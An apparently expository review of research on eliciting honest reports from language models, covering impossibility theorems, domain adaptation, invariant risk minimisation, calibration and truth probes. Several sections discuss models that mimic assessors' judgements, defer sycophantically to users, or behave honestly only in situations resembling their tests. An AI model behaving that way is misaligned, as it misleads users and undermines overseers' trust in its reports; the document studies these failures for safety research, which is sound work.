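Suppose the assessors mislabel 2 per cent of the training claims in a systematic way, such as by accepting popular medical myths. The assessor rule, which predicts their judgements, fits every label, while the truth rule disagrees with 2 per cent of them. With 50 training claims, the truth rule still has a 36 per cent chance of matching every label (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). With 500 claims, the chance falls to about 1 in 24,000. Collecting more data of the same kind therefore makes the two rules easier to tell apart, but the evidence favours the assessor rule, even though it is the wrong one.

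Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove versions of both results for honesty, where the right answer is the system's own best guess. They call a system robustly capable if it earns the highest expected reward under every change in its environment. If the assessor makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable system reproduces the assessor's judgements and is dishonest. If the 2 per cent were random slips rather than learnable mistakes, no rule could predict them, and telling the truth would still earn the best score on average.

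Their other theorem assumes perfect feedback in training. Training may still produce a system that reproduces the assessor's judgements if the assessor would make mistakes anywhere outside the training conditions. In their example, a model learns to label code as correct or incorrect from a human engineer's labels. All the labels are right, but the model is later given code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find. Predicting correctness and predicting the engineer's verdict fit the training labels equally well, but they give different answers on the new code.

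Developers can deal with systematic mistakes in the labels by correcting them or by dropping the questions that assessors get wrong. But if the labels are already correct and fit more than one rule, adding more correct labels on the same kind of question doesn't help distinguish between the rules.

The theorem for perfect feedback also depends on the strong condition that training doesn't favor some systems over others when all are robustly capable in the training conditions. Actual training methods produce some rules much more readily than others, and if they produce honest rules most readily, the theorem is no obstacle. Friedl and colleagues prove that such training can go wrong but don't estimate how often it will.

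### Christiano's proposed test

*Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (Christiano, 2021) proposes an experiment with a model that has learned to predict both English and French text but has seen few translations. Developers ask the model questions in English about the grammar of French sentences, the meanings of their words, and their tone, such as whether the writer sounds angry or sad. The assessors pretend to know no French, so they can check grammar and definitions with a textbook and a dictionary, but they can't check tone. Developers train the model to answer the kinds of question the assessors can check, and then bilingual speakers mark its answers about tone.

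| | Grammar | Definitions | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the knowledge to predict text | Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Gives plausible answers | Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Gives accurate answers | Trained | Trained | Tested only |

The top row shows how the design separates honesty from knowledge, which an ordinary test of accuracy on a new subject does not do. A model that predicts French well must already pick up on tone, because tone affects which words come next. If it then answers questions about tone badly, it is probably failing to report what it knows rather than lacking the knowledge.

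Christiano suggests other ways to divide the questions, such as training on German and Spanish and testing on French, or training on school-level sentences and testing on college-level ones. He wants only three to five kinds of question, although models usually generalise better from a thousand. The situation he cares about has only a few big jumps. The last is from questions people can answer with great effort to questions they never get right.

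He guessed that training on two kinds of question would not be enough for the third. He was more hopeful about adding the middle row of the table, where assessors reward plausible answers about tone. Someone who knows no French can still see that "*en colère* means 'angry'" doesn't answer a question about whether the writer is angry or sad. Assessors can also compare the claimed tone with the literal meaning, or ask about the same phrase in several contexts and penalise contradictions. Still, he put the chance of a strong positive result at only about 50 per cent.

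### Whether coherence checks can single out honesty

Christiano argues that each check on a model's answers about tone eliminates more of the huge number of bad ways to answer. The remaining rules produce either true answers or very convincing bluffs. Since training already forces the model to tell the truth about grammar and definitions, telling the truth about everything may be the easiest remaining rule to learn. In the comments, he pictures the remaining rules as isolated points, though he admits that this is too optimistic if taken literally.

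The AI researcher Jonathan Uesato disagreed. He replied that complete honesty fits the training, but so do being coherent and often inaccurate, and "every level of inaccuracy between these two points". He expected the checks to make answers much more plausible but only somewhat more correct, which would make the remaining errors harder to spot. He put the chance of a negative result above 80 per cent, "as a really rough number".

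Uesato is right about the logic, as the impossibility theorems also show, but knowing how many rules fit the data isn't enough to predict which one training will find. Countless rules fit any finite set of examples, yet neural networks often generalise well. A preference for simple rules also counts against many of his intermediate cases. A model that reported tone correctly except in some arbitrary 5 per cent of sentences would need a complicated rule, because it would have to store which sentences they were.

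Some inaccurate rules are short, which is a problem for Christiano. One is "work out the tone from the dictionary meanings, as an English reader would". A model following this rule would consistently miss irony. It would also pass every check that an English reader with a dictionary could apply, because it reasons as that reader does. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which announces a contest for solutions to ARC's problem, describes the general form of this rule, the "human simulator". The system correctly translates its observations into human terms, then fills in everything unseen as a human looking at the same data would. Its answers can be as coherent as human beliefs and still be wrong. Adding more coherence checks doesn't eliminate this rule if the same assessor runs them.

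The argument then depends entirely on which rule is easier to learn. Reporting one's own knowledge looks simpler than predicting what somebody else would conclude from less information. But a language model has already learned a lot about predicting people, and it can reuse what it learned. Translating its knowledge into human terms may also get harder as its knowledge outgrows ours, while predicting a human assessor won't necessarily get harder. Christiano thought that models like GPT-3 would probably not learn to tell people what they want to hear in this sense, but that it would eventually become a severe problem. Even by his account, then, a good result on French would be weak evidence about much more capable systems.

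Christiano and Uesato also disagreed about how much one answer can confirm another. Christiano argued that when the correct answers to some questions completely determine the answer to another, checking that all the answers are consistent guarantees that the last one is correct too. For example, the date of a recall and today's date determine the number of days since the recall. Uesato replied that such strict dependence is rare, which seems right for the cases that matter. In the painkiller example, the batch numbers, the dates and the list of shops would fit a packaging defect just as well as contamination.

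Uesato was more confident than his evidence justified. He pointed to systems that had learned to exploit flaws in their reward, and to summarisers that developers trained with less careful raters. Christiano answered that careless raters also pay little attention to coherence, and that nobody had asked those systems several related questions and checked whether the answers agreed. So these cases show only that weak plausibility checks fail, which neither of them doubted.

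The disagreement is partly about what would count as success. Uesato expected the trained model to get a fair number of tone questions right, which he thought many people would find impressive. But he called the likely result negative because he expected the model to do worse than one trained directly on tone. Christiano's eventual standard was even stricter, requiring answers to reflect everything the system knows.

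Another commenter pointed out that the numbers could be hard to interpret. Suppose the model trained directly on tone gives coherent but wrong answers 10 per cent of the time, and the model trained only for coherence does so 17 per cent of the time. The gap might reflect dishonesty, or it might arise because direct training also teaches a model more about tone and what people mean by it. Christiano said he would tentatively count such a result as negative and would want to see whether the gap closed as models grew.

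### What the theorems leave open

The impossibility theorems describe the worst case. Every learner fails on some labelling of the target, but it won't necessarily encounter that labelling. In the row of 2,000 claims, most people would guess that the even-numbered claims are false, like their neighbours. That may be a good guess, even though the theorems rule out a guarantee that it is correct.

Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, separates what the learner knows beforehand from the data and the relation between the domains. He also describes assumptions that restore guarantees. One is that every target input occurs in the source at least some fraction C as often as in the target. If the labelling is also the same in both domains, target error is at most source error divided by C. With C at one tenth, a source error of 1 per cent guarantees a target error of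 at most 10 per cent. For truthfulness, even a modest share of hard questions in training would help a great deal, provided someone can label them correctly. If nobody can, those questions never enter the training data, so C is 0 and the bound gives no guarantee.

Another assumption is that inputs close together nearly always have the same label. This would make "all false" the answer for the row of claims. It is risky when applied to wording, though, because "safe for adults" and "safe for infants" are close together, but one may be true and the other false.

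Learning a rule that works in a new domain can take an enormous amount of data, even under generous assumptions. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, assume that the learner knows a very simple class of rules containing one that is perfect for the target. They also assume that the labelling is the same in both domains and that every target input occurs at least half as often in the source as in the target. The number of examples needed in the worst case still grows with the number of possible inputs. Their formula implies that, with a trillion possible inputs, no method can guarantee an error of at most 10 per cent with 90 per cent confidence from fewer than about 775,000 examples, labelled and unlabelled combined. If training on a few thousand biographies does make a model more truthful about drugs, something that such theorems leave out must explain it,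 and pretraining is the obvious candidate.

Pretraining affects which rule a model learns. Christiano notes that honest answers to questions about French sentences are close to what a model sees in pretraining, while convincing nonsense about them is not. That should favour honesty in his experiment, but he expects the advantage to disappear for tasks that no human understands, because nobody has written honest answers for the model to imitate. He therefore suggests also testing a system that plays a game such as StarCraft but has never read about the game.

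A model's prior leanings can also favour the wrong rule. People mostly write what they believe and what they expect readers to accept, so ordinary text contains many examples in which the true statement is also the accepted one, and relatively few in which the two differ. Models do sometimes produce the accepted answer over the true one, and Anthropic has built test settings in which they switch to answers that please the user.

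## Training for what stays the same across domains

When two rules fit every label in one domain, labels from a second domain can sometimes separate them. Suppose a classifier judges claims by an internal signal that tracks truth and by how many websites repeat them. Among widely repeated claims, 90 per cent of those about biography are true, compared with 80 per cent of those about film plots. The link between popularity and truth might weaken further, or even reverse, for claims about medicine. If the internal signal relates to truth in the same way in both of the first two domains, a learner that compared them could keep the signal and discard popularity before it saw any medical claims.

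Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, illustrate the idea with a network that learns to recognise cows by the green pasture behind them and then fails on cows at the beach. If 80 per cent of cows photographed in one country stand on grass, and 90 per cent in another, the difference suggests that grass is an unreliable clue. Researchers usually lose this information by shuffling data from all sources together. Plain pooled training, which minimises the average error on the shuffled data, then uses any clue that helps on average.

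### Making the domains indistinguishable

One approach is to remove information that identifies the domain. An encoder turns each claim into a representation, which is a list of numbers. From this representation, a truth classifier predicts whether the claim is true, and a domain classifier predicts whether it came from the source or target domain. Developers train the encoder to make the truth classifier more accurate and the domain classifier less accurate. They need truth labels only for the source claims.

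This approach is based on an upper bound on target error, ε_S + ½d + λ. Training on source labels reduces the source error ε_S, and matching the two domains' representations reduces d, the distance between them. But λ, the lowest combined error that any single rule can achieve on both domains, also depends on the representation, and matching can increase it.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give an example in which each input is a single number x:

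- Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 when x is above −½.
- Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 when x is below 1½.

The rule "answer 1 between −½ and 1½" makes no errors in either domain. If the encoder adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input, both domains are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so no domain classifier can beat chance. But the positive cases are now the upper half of the source and the lower half of the target. Any answer a rule gives for a number is right in one domain and wrong in the other, so the rule's two error rates add up to 1, and a rule with no source errors gets every target case wrong.

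This doesn't contradict the bound, because the encoder raised λ from 0 to 1. Without target labels, though, developers would see only a perfect source score and a perfect match. Something similar could happen with claims. The representation might record only how detailed a claim is compared with others on its subject, while the true claims are the more detailed half of the biography claims but the less detailed half of the drug claims.

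An encoder that replaced each target input x with 2 − x would have worked, because it would match the domains just as well and put the positive cases in the upper half of both. The training objective gives the two encoders the same score, so the ambiguity is now between encoders instead of between rules.

### When one domain has more true claims than the other

In that example, half the cases are positive in both domains. If the shares differ, perfect matching is certain to cause errors. Zhao and colleagues prove that

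ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ (d_JS(labels) − d_JS(representations))²

whenever the labels differ between the domains at least as much as the representations do. Here d_JS is the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence between source and target. The paper has this divergence running from 0 to 1, which implies logarithms to base 2.

Suppose 90 per cent of a model's claims are true in the source and 40 per cent in the target. The average share is 65 per cent. Writing H(p) for the entropy in bits of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, the divergence between the labels is

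H(0.65) − ½[H(0.9) + H(0.4)] = 0.934 − ½(0.469 + 0.971) = 0.214

If the representations match perfectly, their distance is 0, and the two error rates must add up to at least half of 0.214, or about 0.11. (Natural logarithms would give 0.07.)

That understates the problem, because a rule that uses only matched representations must accept the same share of claims, a, in both domains. The source error is then at least the gap between a and 0.9, and the target error is at least the gap between a and 0.4, so the two errors add up to at least 0.5. A detector with a source error of 2 per cent would misclassify at least 48 per cent of the target claims. This stronger limit follows from a step in the proof by Zhao and colleagues, who note that their own bound is not always the tightest.

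This is a serious objection to using perfect matching for truthfulness. The share of a model's claims that are true usually differs between domains, and a hallucination detector is most useful where that share is low. Perfect matching would force the detector to report the same rate of hallucination in every domain. Using separate encoders for the source and target would not help, because the same limit applies.

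Partial matching can still be useful. Zhao and colleagues trained a system of this kind to transfer digit recognition between three collections of images. In all four transfers they plotted, target accuracy rose in fewer than ten iterations, then gradually fell while source accuracy kept improving. The effect was larger when they removed 70 per cent of the digits 0 to 4 from one source collection, which made the proportions of each digit differ more between source and target. A developer without target labels wouldn't know when to stop training.

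With several training domains, developers can match these to one another and use no target data at all. Albuquerque, Monteiro and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Distribution Matching*, bound the error in a new domain by the sum of four terms:

- a weighted average of the training errors
- the largest divergence between any two training domains
- the divergence between the new domain and the closest mixture of training domains
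- the difference between the labelling rules

Training can reduce the first two terms, but the third depends on a domain the developers haven't seen. Zheng (2026) finds a similar term in *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* and concedes that nothing can be done about it without target data. A training mixture of biographies and film plots contains no claims about drugs, so transfer to drug claims depends on whether the encoder happens to represent them similarly to the claims in the mixture.

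### Invariant risk minimisation

Matching requires each feature to be equally common in every domain, which is more than transfer needs. An internal signal of truth could appear less often in drug claims and still mean the same thing when it does. In invariant risk minimisation (IRM), Arjovsky and colleagues therefore look for a representation on which the same final rule is best in every training domain.

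Write Φ for the representation, w for the final rule that reads it, and R_e for the error in training domain e, measured by whatever loss function the developers use. The objective is to

minimise Σ_e R_e(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w, subject to w being the best rule on top of Φ in every domain e.

The sum favours accuracy, and the constraint excludes features whose best use varies across domains. With common loss functions, the constraint requires the average label for a given value of Φ to be the same in every training domain.

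A small example shows how IRM differs from matching. Suppose a model must predict Y from X₁, a cause of Y, and X₂, an effect of Y. X₁ and the noise in Y each have variance 10 in one training domain and 20 in the other, while the noise in X₂ always has variance 1. The best prediction from both features gives X₂ a weight of 10/11 in one domain and 20/21 in the other. Pooled training therefore relies almost entirely on X₂, and would fail badly in a domain where something else determined X₂. The best prediction from X₁ alone gives it a weight of 1 in both domains, so IRM can keep X₁. Matching would discard X₁ because its variance differs between domains.

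The constraint is hard to enforce, since checking it means solving a separate optimisation problem for each domain. The practical version fixes w at the number 1, treats Φ as the whole predictor, and adds a penalty:

minimise Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + c × (slope of R_e(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ] over Φ

The constant c determines how much invariance counts relative to accuracy. If the predictor's scores are too extreme in some domain, shrinking them all slightly would reduce the error there, so the slope is not zero. The penalty then pushes Φ towards features that need no such correction in any domain.

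Arjovsky and colleagues tested this version on coloured images of handwritten digits. The task was to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, but they flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so shape alone could give at most 75 per cent accuracy. They coloured each image red or green. Colour agreed with the label for 80 per cent of images in one training domain, 90 per cent in the other, and only 10 per cent in the test domain.

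| Method | Accuracy in training domains | Accuracy in test domain |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Pooled training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible from shape alone | 75% | 75% |

IRM lowered training accuracy by 17 points and raised accuracy in the test domain by 50. Its performance was fairly close to that of a model trained without colour, even though the researchers had not specified that colour was the misleading feature. But they built this task around one conspicuous misleading feature, whose reliability differed between the two training domains. Claims about people, films and drugs, by contrast, differ in many ways at once.

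### How many training domains it takes

Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, for linear representations, invariance across enough training domains implies invariance across all domains, provided the training domains are sufficiently varied. For inputs with d dimensions and a representation of rank r, roughly the number of independent features it keeps, the theorem requires about d − r + d/r domains. A probe that takes 4,096 activations as input and keeps 64 features would need about 4,096 domains. They call the theorem pessimistic, and two domains were enough in their coloured-digits experiment. They could not prove a non-linear version.

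Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, find a sharper threshold in a simplified model. Some features have the same relationship with the label in every domain, while the relationship varies for others, called environmental features. The learner has unlimited data from each training domain, so any failure isn't due to too few examples. In the linear case, IRM finds the ideal invariant predictor if there are more training domains than environmental features. Otherwise, its best solution uses environmental features.

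Suppose there are two such features, popularity and formality of wording. The table gives the average scores of true claims. False claims have the opposite averages, and the scores have the same spread everywhere.

| Domain | Popularity | Formality | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies (training) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Film plots (training) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Drugs (new) | −2 | 0 | −2 |

Each feature is more informative in one training domain than in the other, but their sum is equally informative in both. A predictor that adds the sum to the real signal of truth therefore satisfies IRM's constraint. IRM selects this predictor over the signal alone because the extra information lowers its training error. For drugs, however, the sum's correlation with truth is reversed. A third training domain where the sum related differently to truth would reveal that the sum is unstable, but if there were also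 a third unstable feature, some new combination would generally fit all three domains.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that a predictor can satisfy the constraint using environmental features alone. If these features are informative enough in training, the predictor has a lower training error than the ideal invariant predictor. Low training error and a satisfied constraint are therefore not evidence that a predictor uses any stable signal.

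Non-linear predictors can fail in another way. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct one that ignores the environmental features for inputs close to the training domains. For all other inputs, it behaves like a predictor trained on pooled data. With 100 environmental features and one choice of what counts as close, their formula implies that it differs from the ideal predictor on at most about four training examples in a million. This difference barely affects the IRM penalty. But in a new domain that is far enough from the training domains and reverses the environmental correlations strongly enough, the constructed predictor's error rate can exceed 97 per cent.

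This predictor is much like a model that is honest in every situation resembling its tests and follows some other rule elsewhere. The theorem proves only that such a predictor exists and scores well, not that ordinary training would find it, but it still undermines the guarantee that motivated IRM. Training domains that covered the whole range of possible cases would rule the predictor out, but Rosenfeld and colleagues expect that, with that much coverage, pooled training would do just as well as IRM.

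### Calibration in every domain at once

Expected calibration error can hide the kind of variation that IRM is meant to detect. Suppose a classifier's confidence is 90 per cent, but it is right 85 per cent of the time in one domain and 95 per cent in another. If both domains have the same number of cases, the classifier is perfectly calibrated on the pooled data. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) use the same figures in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* for a classifier that predicts illness in two hospitals. They treat the discrepancy as a reason to suspect that the classifier relies on an unstable feature.

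"On Calibration and Out-of-Domain Generalization" proves that a classifier calibrated in every training domain is also invariant, meaning that each score implies the same probability of a positive label in all of them. Conversely, if a classifier is invariant, remapping its scores can make it calibrated in every training domain without increasing its mean squared error in any of them. Developers can therefore test for this invariance with standard calibration measures.

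Their main theorem says when calibration in the training domains guarantees calibration in new ones. Put in terms of claims, its conditions are:

- The classifier is linear, so it turns a weighted sum of features into a probability.
- Among true claims, and separately among false ones, the features follow bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions.
- The stable features have the same distributions in every domain once truth is fixed, while those of the unstable features vary.
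- The share of true claims is the same in every domain.
- There are more than twice as many training domains as unstable features, and the domains are in "general position", which means that they vary in enough different directions. Almost every set of domains meets this last requirement.

Under these conditions, a classifier that is calibrated in every training domain gives zero weight to every unstable feature, so it is also calibrated in every new domain of the same kind. With ten unstable features, this takes at least 21 training domains, compared with 11 in the linear result of Rosenfeld and colleagues.

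Rosenfeld and colleagues also assume the condition on the share of true claims, which is easy to overlook. Suppose an internal signal is present in 80 per cent of true claims and 20 per cent of false ones in every domain, which would ordinarily count as stable. Where 90 per cent of claims are true, a claim with the signal has a 97 per cent chance of being true. Where 40 per cent are true, the chance is only 73 per cent. No single confidence level for the signal is calibrated in both domains, so a method that requires calibration everywhere would reject the signal or look for something else to combine it with.

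A companion theorem by Wald and colleagues, about predicting a quantity instead of a yes or no, allows the average answer to change between domains. It requires the predictor's inputs to include the causes of that change. For truthfulness, those causes might include how much the model has learned about a subject. Training on biographies and pharmacology together could then produce good calibration in both if the activations also contain information about gaps in what the model has learned.

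A classifier can be calibrated while giving every claim the same confidence, so Wald and colleagues combine calibration with ordinary accuracy. They choose between models by average calibration error across the training domains, adjust a finished model's scores, or add a penalty for poor calibration during training. They report significantly better performance in unseen domains on the coloured digits and on four datasets from WILDS, a benchmark of more realistic shifts.

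### Comparisons with plain pooled training

A method that beats pooled training on a task designed to make pooled training fail may still have no advantage elsewhere. The DomainBed study, led by Ishaan Gulrajani, one of the four researchers behind IRM, compared many such methods with carefully tuned pooled training. Wald and colleagues call its view of the field "sobering". They cite it as showing that pooled training and data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training examples) are strong and that choosing between models is difficult. Albuquerque and colleagues also acknowledge that pooled training is often a strong baseline, although their own method did better on the benchmarks they used.

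The coloured digits show why it is difficult to choose between models. Selecting by accuracy in the training domains would have picked the pooled model, which failed in the test domain. Selecting by accuracy in the test domain would have picked the right model, but it requires labels from that domain, which the method is supposed to do without. The same problem affects the choice of c, the weight on the penalty.

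There is also reason to expect pooled training to do better on truth than on coloured digits. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest that pooled training is especially useful when some available rule makes no errors in any domain. Colour predicted the digits' training labels better than shape did because a quarter of the labels were random. If truth labels are correct, popularity can't predict them better than truth does, and if the pooled data include some popular myths, only the truth rule fits every label.

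This argument is weaker for subjects the model barely knows. There its internal signal of truth is noisy, like the digit shapes, and a superficial clue may predict the labels better. Pooled training would then favor the clue. Comparing domains would be most useful here, if the training domains were varied enough to show that the clue is unreliable.

Recent work has not removed the need for varied domains. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization*, Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025) say that a newer variant of IRM generally fails to generalise to new domains without extra conditions. They attribute this to training domains that are not diverse enough and a penalty that is too inflexible. In their method, the strength of the penalty changes during training, with one set of parameters increasing it while the predictor tries to reduce the total loss.

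Wang and colleagues report better results than the earlier variant "in most situations". This is progress among IRM methods, but it doesn't show that they beat well-tuned pooled training. The paper also proves that the training procedure converges under a suitable schedule of step sizes. That helps anyone running the method, but the resulting predictor could still depend on a feature that seems stable across the training domains and isn't stable elsewhere.

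### Aligning a hallucination detector across models

*TruthPrInt* (Duan, Kong and colleagues, 2025) applies a form of matching to models that describe images. A hallucination here is an object the model mentions that is not in the picture. The researchers had MiniGPT-4 describe several thousand images and recorded its activations just before each object word. They then trained a small neural network to predict from these activations whether the object would be a hallucination, using 2,716 examples of each kind.

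The detector has limited overall accuracy, but at a threshold that flags only 1 per cent of real objects, it flags close to 20 per cent of hallucinated ones. About a tenth of the objects in MiniGPT-4's captions are hallucinated, so roughly 70 per cent of the objects flagged at that threshold would be hallucinated.

When Duan and colleagues moved the detector to a different model and a different set of images, it performed poorly on the raw activations. They therefore added an alignment step that needs no labels from the new model:

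1. Centre and rescale the activations from each model separately.
2. For each model, find the 64 directions in which its activations vary most.
3. Compute how the two sets of directions line up, and use the result to rotate the new model's directions towards those of MiniGPT-4.
4. Train the detector on MiniGPT-4's activations along its own directions, and apply it to the new model's activations along the rotated ones.

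Duan and colleagues argue that the directions of greatest variation preserve the information about hallucination. This is an assumption, because a model's activations could vary most with the scene or the caption's style. The method also has a milder version of the problem that Zhao and colleagues identified. If one model hallucinates more than another, centring removes part of that difference. But the representations are only approximately matched, so the limit for perfectly matched ones does not apply.

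In the full system, an alarm sends the model back to the word it was least confident about in the sentence. The model picks its next candidate for that word and continues from there. It can do this up to five times. The table compares this system with ordinary decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next word. The detector was trained only on MiniGPT-4, and the threshold was the same for every model.

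| Model | Captions with a hallucinated object | Share of mentioned objects that are hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 (new images only) | 29.5% → 16.9% | 11.7% → 7.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 19.6% → 10.3% | 6.1% → 3.9% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 23.6% → 11.1% | 8.6% → 5.3% |
| Qwen2-VL | 12.0% → 6.2% | 4.9% → 3.4% |
| InternVL-2.5 | 13.2% → 3.2% | 4.8% → 3.0% |

The improvement on unfamiliar models is about as large as on MiniGPT-4, which is encouraging, but these results are for the whole system, and the rewriting may account for much of the gain. Duan and colleagues isolate the effect of alignment only in their curves of detector performance, where alignment clearly helps.

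The two measures also improve by different amounts. For InternVL-2.5, the share of captions with a hallucination fell by three quarters, but the share of objects that were hallucinated fell by little more than a third. The captions may mention fewer objects, or the remaining errors may be concentrated in fewer captions. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that a stricter threshold makes descriptions more truthful but less varied, although longer captions from MiniGPT-4 mentioned about as many objects as they did with other methods.

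All of these tests use the same request for a detailed description of an image, so they vary the model and image collection but hardly vary the subject or format. One other test changed the format by asking MiniGPT-4 yes-or-no questions about whether certain objects were in a picture, but the share of its "yes" answers that were correct rose only from 60.7 to 61.0 per cent. The detector had learned to give a warning just before the model names an object, which doesn't happen when the model answers "yes".

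## Probes and lie detectors tested on unfamiliar domains

A language model processes text in successive stages called layers, each of which produces numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation from one layer by a weight and adds up the results. A high total counts as "true". The weights define a direction in the space of activations, which researchers call a truth direction. To test whether truth has the same direction in different domains, they train a probe on labelled statements about one subject, such as cities, and apply it unchanged to statements about another, such as chemistry.

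Testing a probe on a new kind of statement is more informative if researchers also train a second probe on that kind. Suppose a probe trained on statements about cities fails on chemistry, but a probe trained on chemistry succeeds. The activations must then contain information about which chemical statements are true, and the cities probe was using the wrong part of them. If the chemistry probe fails too, there may be no linear signal to find.

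### Early results for and against a universal direction

In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell found that a small classifier trained on statements about several subjects could judge the truth of statements about another. Levinstein and Herrmann tested the same approach on sentences containing "not", and accuracy fell by roughly 20 per cent, according to the literature review in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025).

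In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a probe on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. The probe correctly classified about 82 per cent of new answers from that set, but averaged only 54 per cent on eight other datasets, where guessing would give 50. When they trained on 41 datasets covering 14 kinds of task, accuracy rose to about 70 per cent on three kinds of task not used in training. Ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800, so the gain came from the variety of datasets rather than the number of examples.

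Liu and colleagues took this as a sign that the model may contain a universal boundary between true and false, but 70 per cent is well short of universal. Simply asking the model whether each answer was correct gave 65 per cent, and a probe also trained on examples from the test datasets reached 79.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that the trouble with negation depends on the layer. They trained probes at every layer of a 32-layer Llama model on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on new sentences of that form. On negated sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, meaning they ranked almost every false sentence above almost every true one.

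One rule that would produce this result is to label a sentence true whenever the city and country in it belong together. That rule is right for plain sentences and wrong for negated ones. In the middle layers, a probe trained on the same sentences handled both forms. A researcher who tested the probes only on plain sentences would have had no reason to prefer layer 16 to layer 6.

### Different tasks, different directions

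Azizian and colleagues studied a slightly different signal, whether the model's own answer to a question is correct. Their seven question sets included general knowledge, biology and arithmetic word problems. Probes transferred well among three sets of general-knowledge questions but poorly between those sets and biology or arithmetic.

They then compared the probes' directions using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for orthogonal ones (at right angles). Most pairs had a cosine below 0.5, which they loosely describe as near-orthogonal. The activations have 3,584 dimensions, and two random directions in such a space usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero, so a cosine of 0.3 or 0.4 would indicate quite a lot of shared structure.

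They also trained sparse probes, which use only some of the activations. For most pairs of tasks, fewer than 15 per cent of the chosen activations overlapped. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because when several activations contain similar information, a sparse method tends to pick one of them more or less arbitrarily.

The transfer failures are harder to dismiss. When Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six tasks, it did much worse on a seventh than a probe trained on the seventh alone. A more complex, non-linear detector trained on the same six tasks did no better. Even when they used labels from the seventh task to find the best weighted combination of the other six directions, the result fell short of the probe trained on the seventh.

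In one study, the goal was for probes to accept at most 30 per cent of wrong answers on an unfamiliar task. With ordinary thresholds, they accepted 34 per cent on average, and at least 69 per cent in the worst fifth of cases. A more cautious way of setting the threshold reduced the average to 9 per cent, but it also reduced the share of right answers accepted from 52 to 24 per cent.

Azizian and colleagues conclude that models probably have several geometries of truth and that these are "irreconcilable". But a single probe they trained on all seven tasks did only slightly worse on each task than a probe trained on that task alone, which counts against calling the geometries irreconcilable.

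### Five types of truth and two types of lie

Ying and colleagues tried to explain how both sides could be right. They assembled true and false statements of five types:

- definitional, such as how many sides a triangle has
- empirical, such as the boiling point of water
- logical, such as what follows from two premises
- fictional, such as who carried the ring in *The Lord of the Rings*
- ethical, meaning verdicts on whether a described action is wrong

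The ethical examples came from an existing dataset. A language model wrote the rest, about 1,200 for each type, and the researchers removed poor ones by hand. Some false statements were made by adding "not", others by changing a number or substituting wrong information, so a probe could not succeed just by detecting negation.

The researchers also built two sets of lies. For the sycophantic set, Llama 3.3 70B first answered multiple-choice science questions with no other context. The researchers then repeated each question with a note from a user who claimed relevant expertise and stated an answer. They counted it as a lie if the model switched from its first answer to the user's. In the honest control, the same user favoured the model's first answer.

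For the expectation-inverted set, the researchers prompted the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. They labelled true statements as lies because the user would expect falsehoods.

Probes had an AUROC above 0.95 on new examples from their own training domain. They also transferred well among the five types of truth, and a probe trained on definitions scored 0.99 on empirical facts. On sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies, the same probes scored only about 0.55, close to chance. But a probe trained on all the domains did well on every one.

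Neither set clearly contains lies in the ordinary sense. A professor's stated answer, like the prompts that MASK excludes, is new evidence that might change what the model believes. Llama deferred in only 8.5 per cent of cases, and less often when it was confident. Ying and colleagues got similar results when they kept only confident answers, or only answers that were correct at first, so uncertainty alone probably doesn't explain the failure. But a confident model could still have good reason to defer to an expert.

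The expectation-inverted labels are stranger, because a model that says Paris is in France while playing a dishonest person has said something true that it presumably believes. On this set, a probe that tracked only literal truth would score close to 0, and one that tracked what the user expected would score close to 1. The probes trained on ordinary statements scored about 0.55, so they tracked neither consistently.

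Although the pooled probe works in every domain, it isn't simply a truth detector, because its labels are inverted for the dishonest prompt. It must rank true statements above false ones after an ordinary prompt, and false ones above true ones after the dishonest prompt. No weighted sum of "this statement is true" and "this prompt asks for dishonesty" can do that, so the activations must also contain something that combines the two, such as whether the statement is what the prompt calls for.

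### What pooled success says about λ

The ideal joint error of two domains, the λ in the domain adaptation bound, is the lowest total error that a single probe can have on both, so λ must be small if any probe does well on both. The first direction that Ying and colleagues extracted from the pooled data was 85 per cent accurate on logical statements, its worst domain, and 100 per cent accurate on a test about concealing insider trading, its best. λ is therefore at most about 0.15 for those two domains and at most about 0.30 for any other pair.

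Yet probes trained on factual statements performed close to chance on sycophancy. A rule that worked for both existed, but training produced a different one that fit the factual statements equally well. This is the same problem as with the truth rule and the popularity rule, but in a real model.

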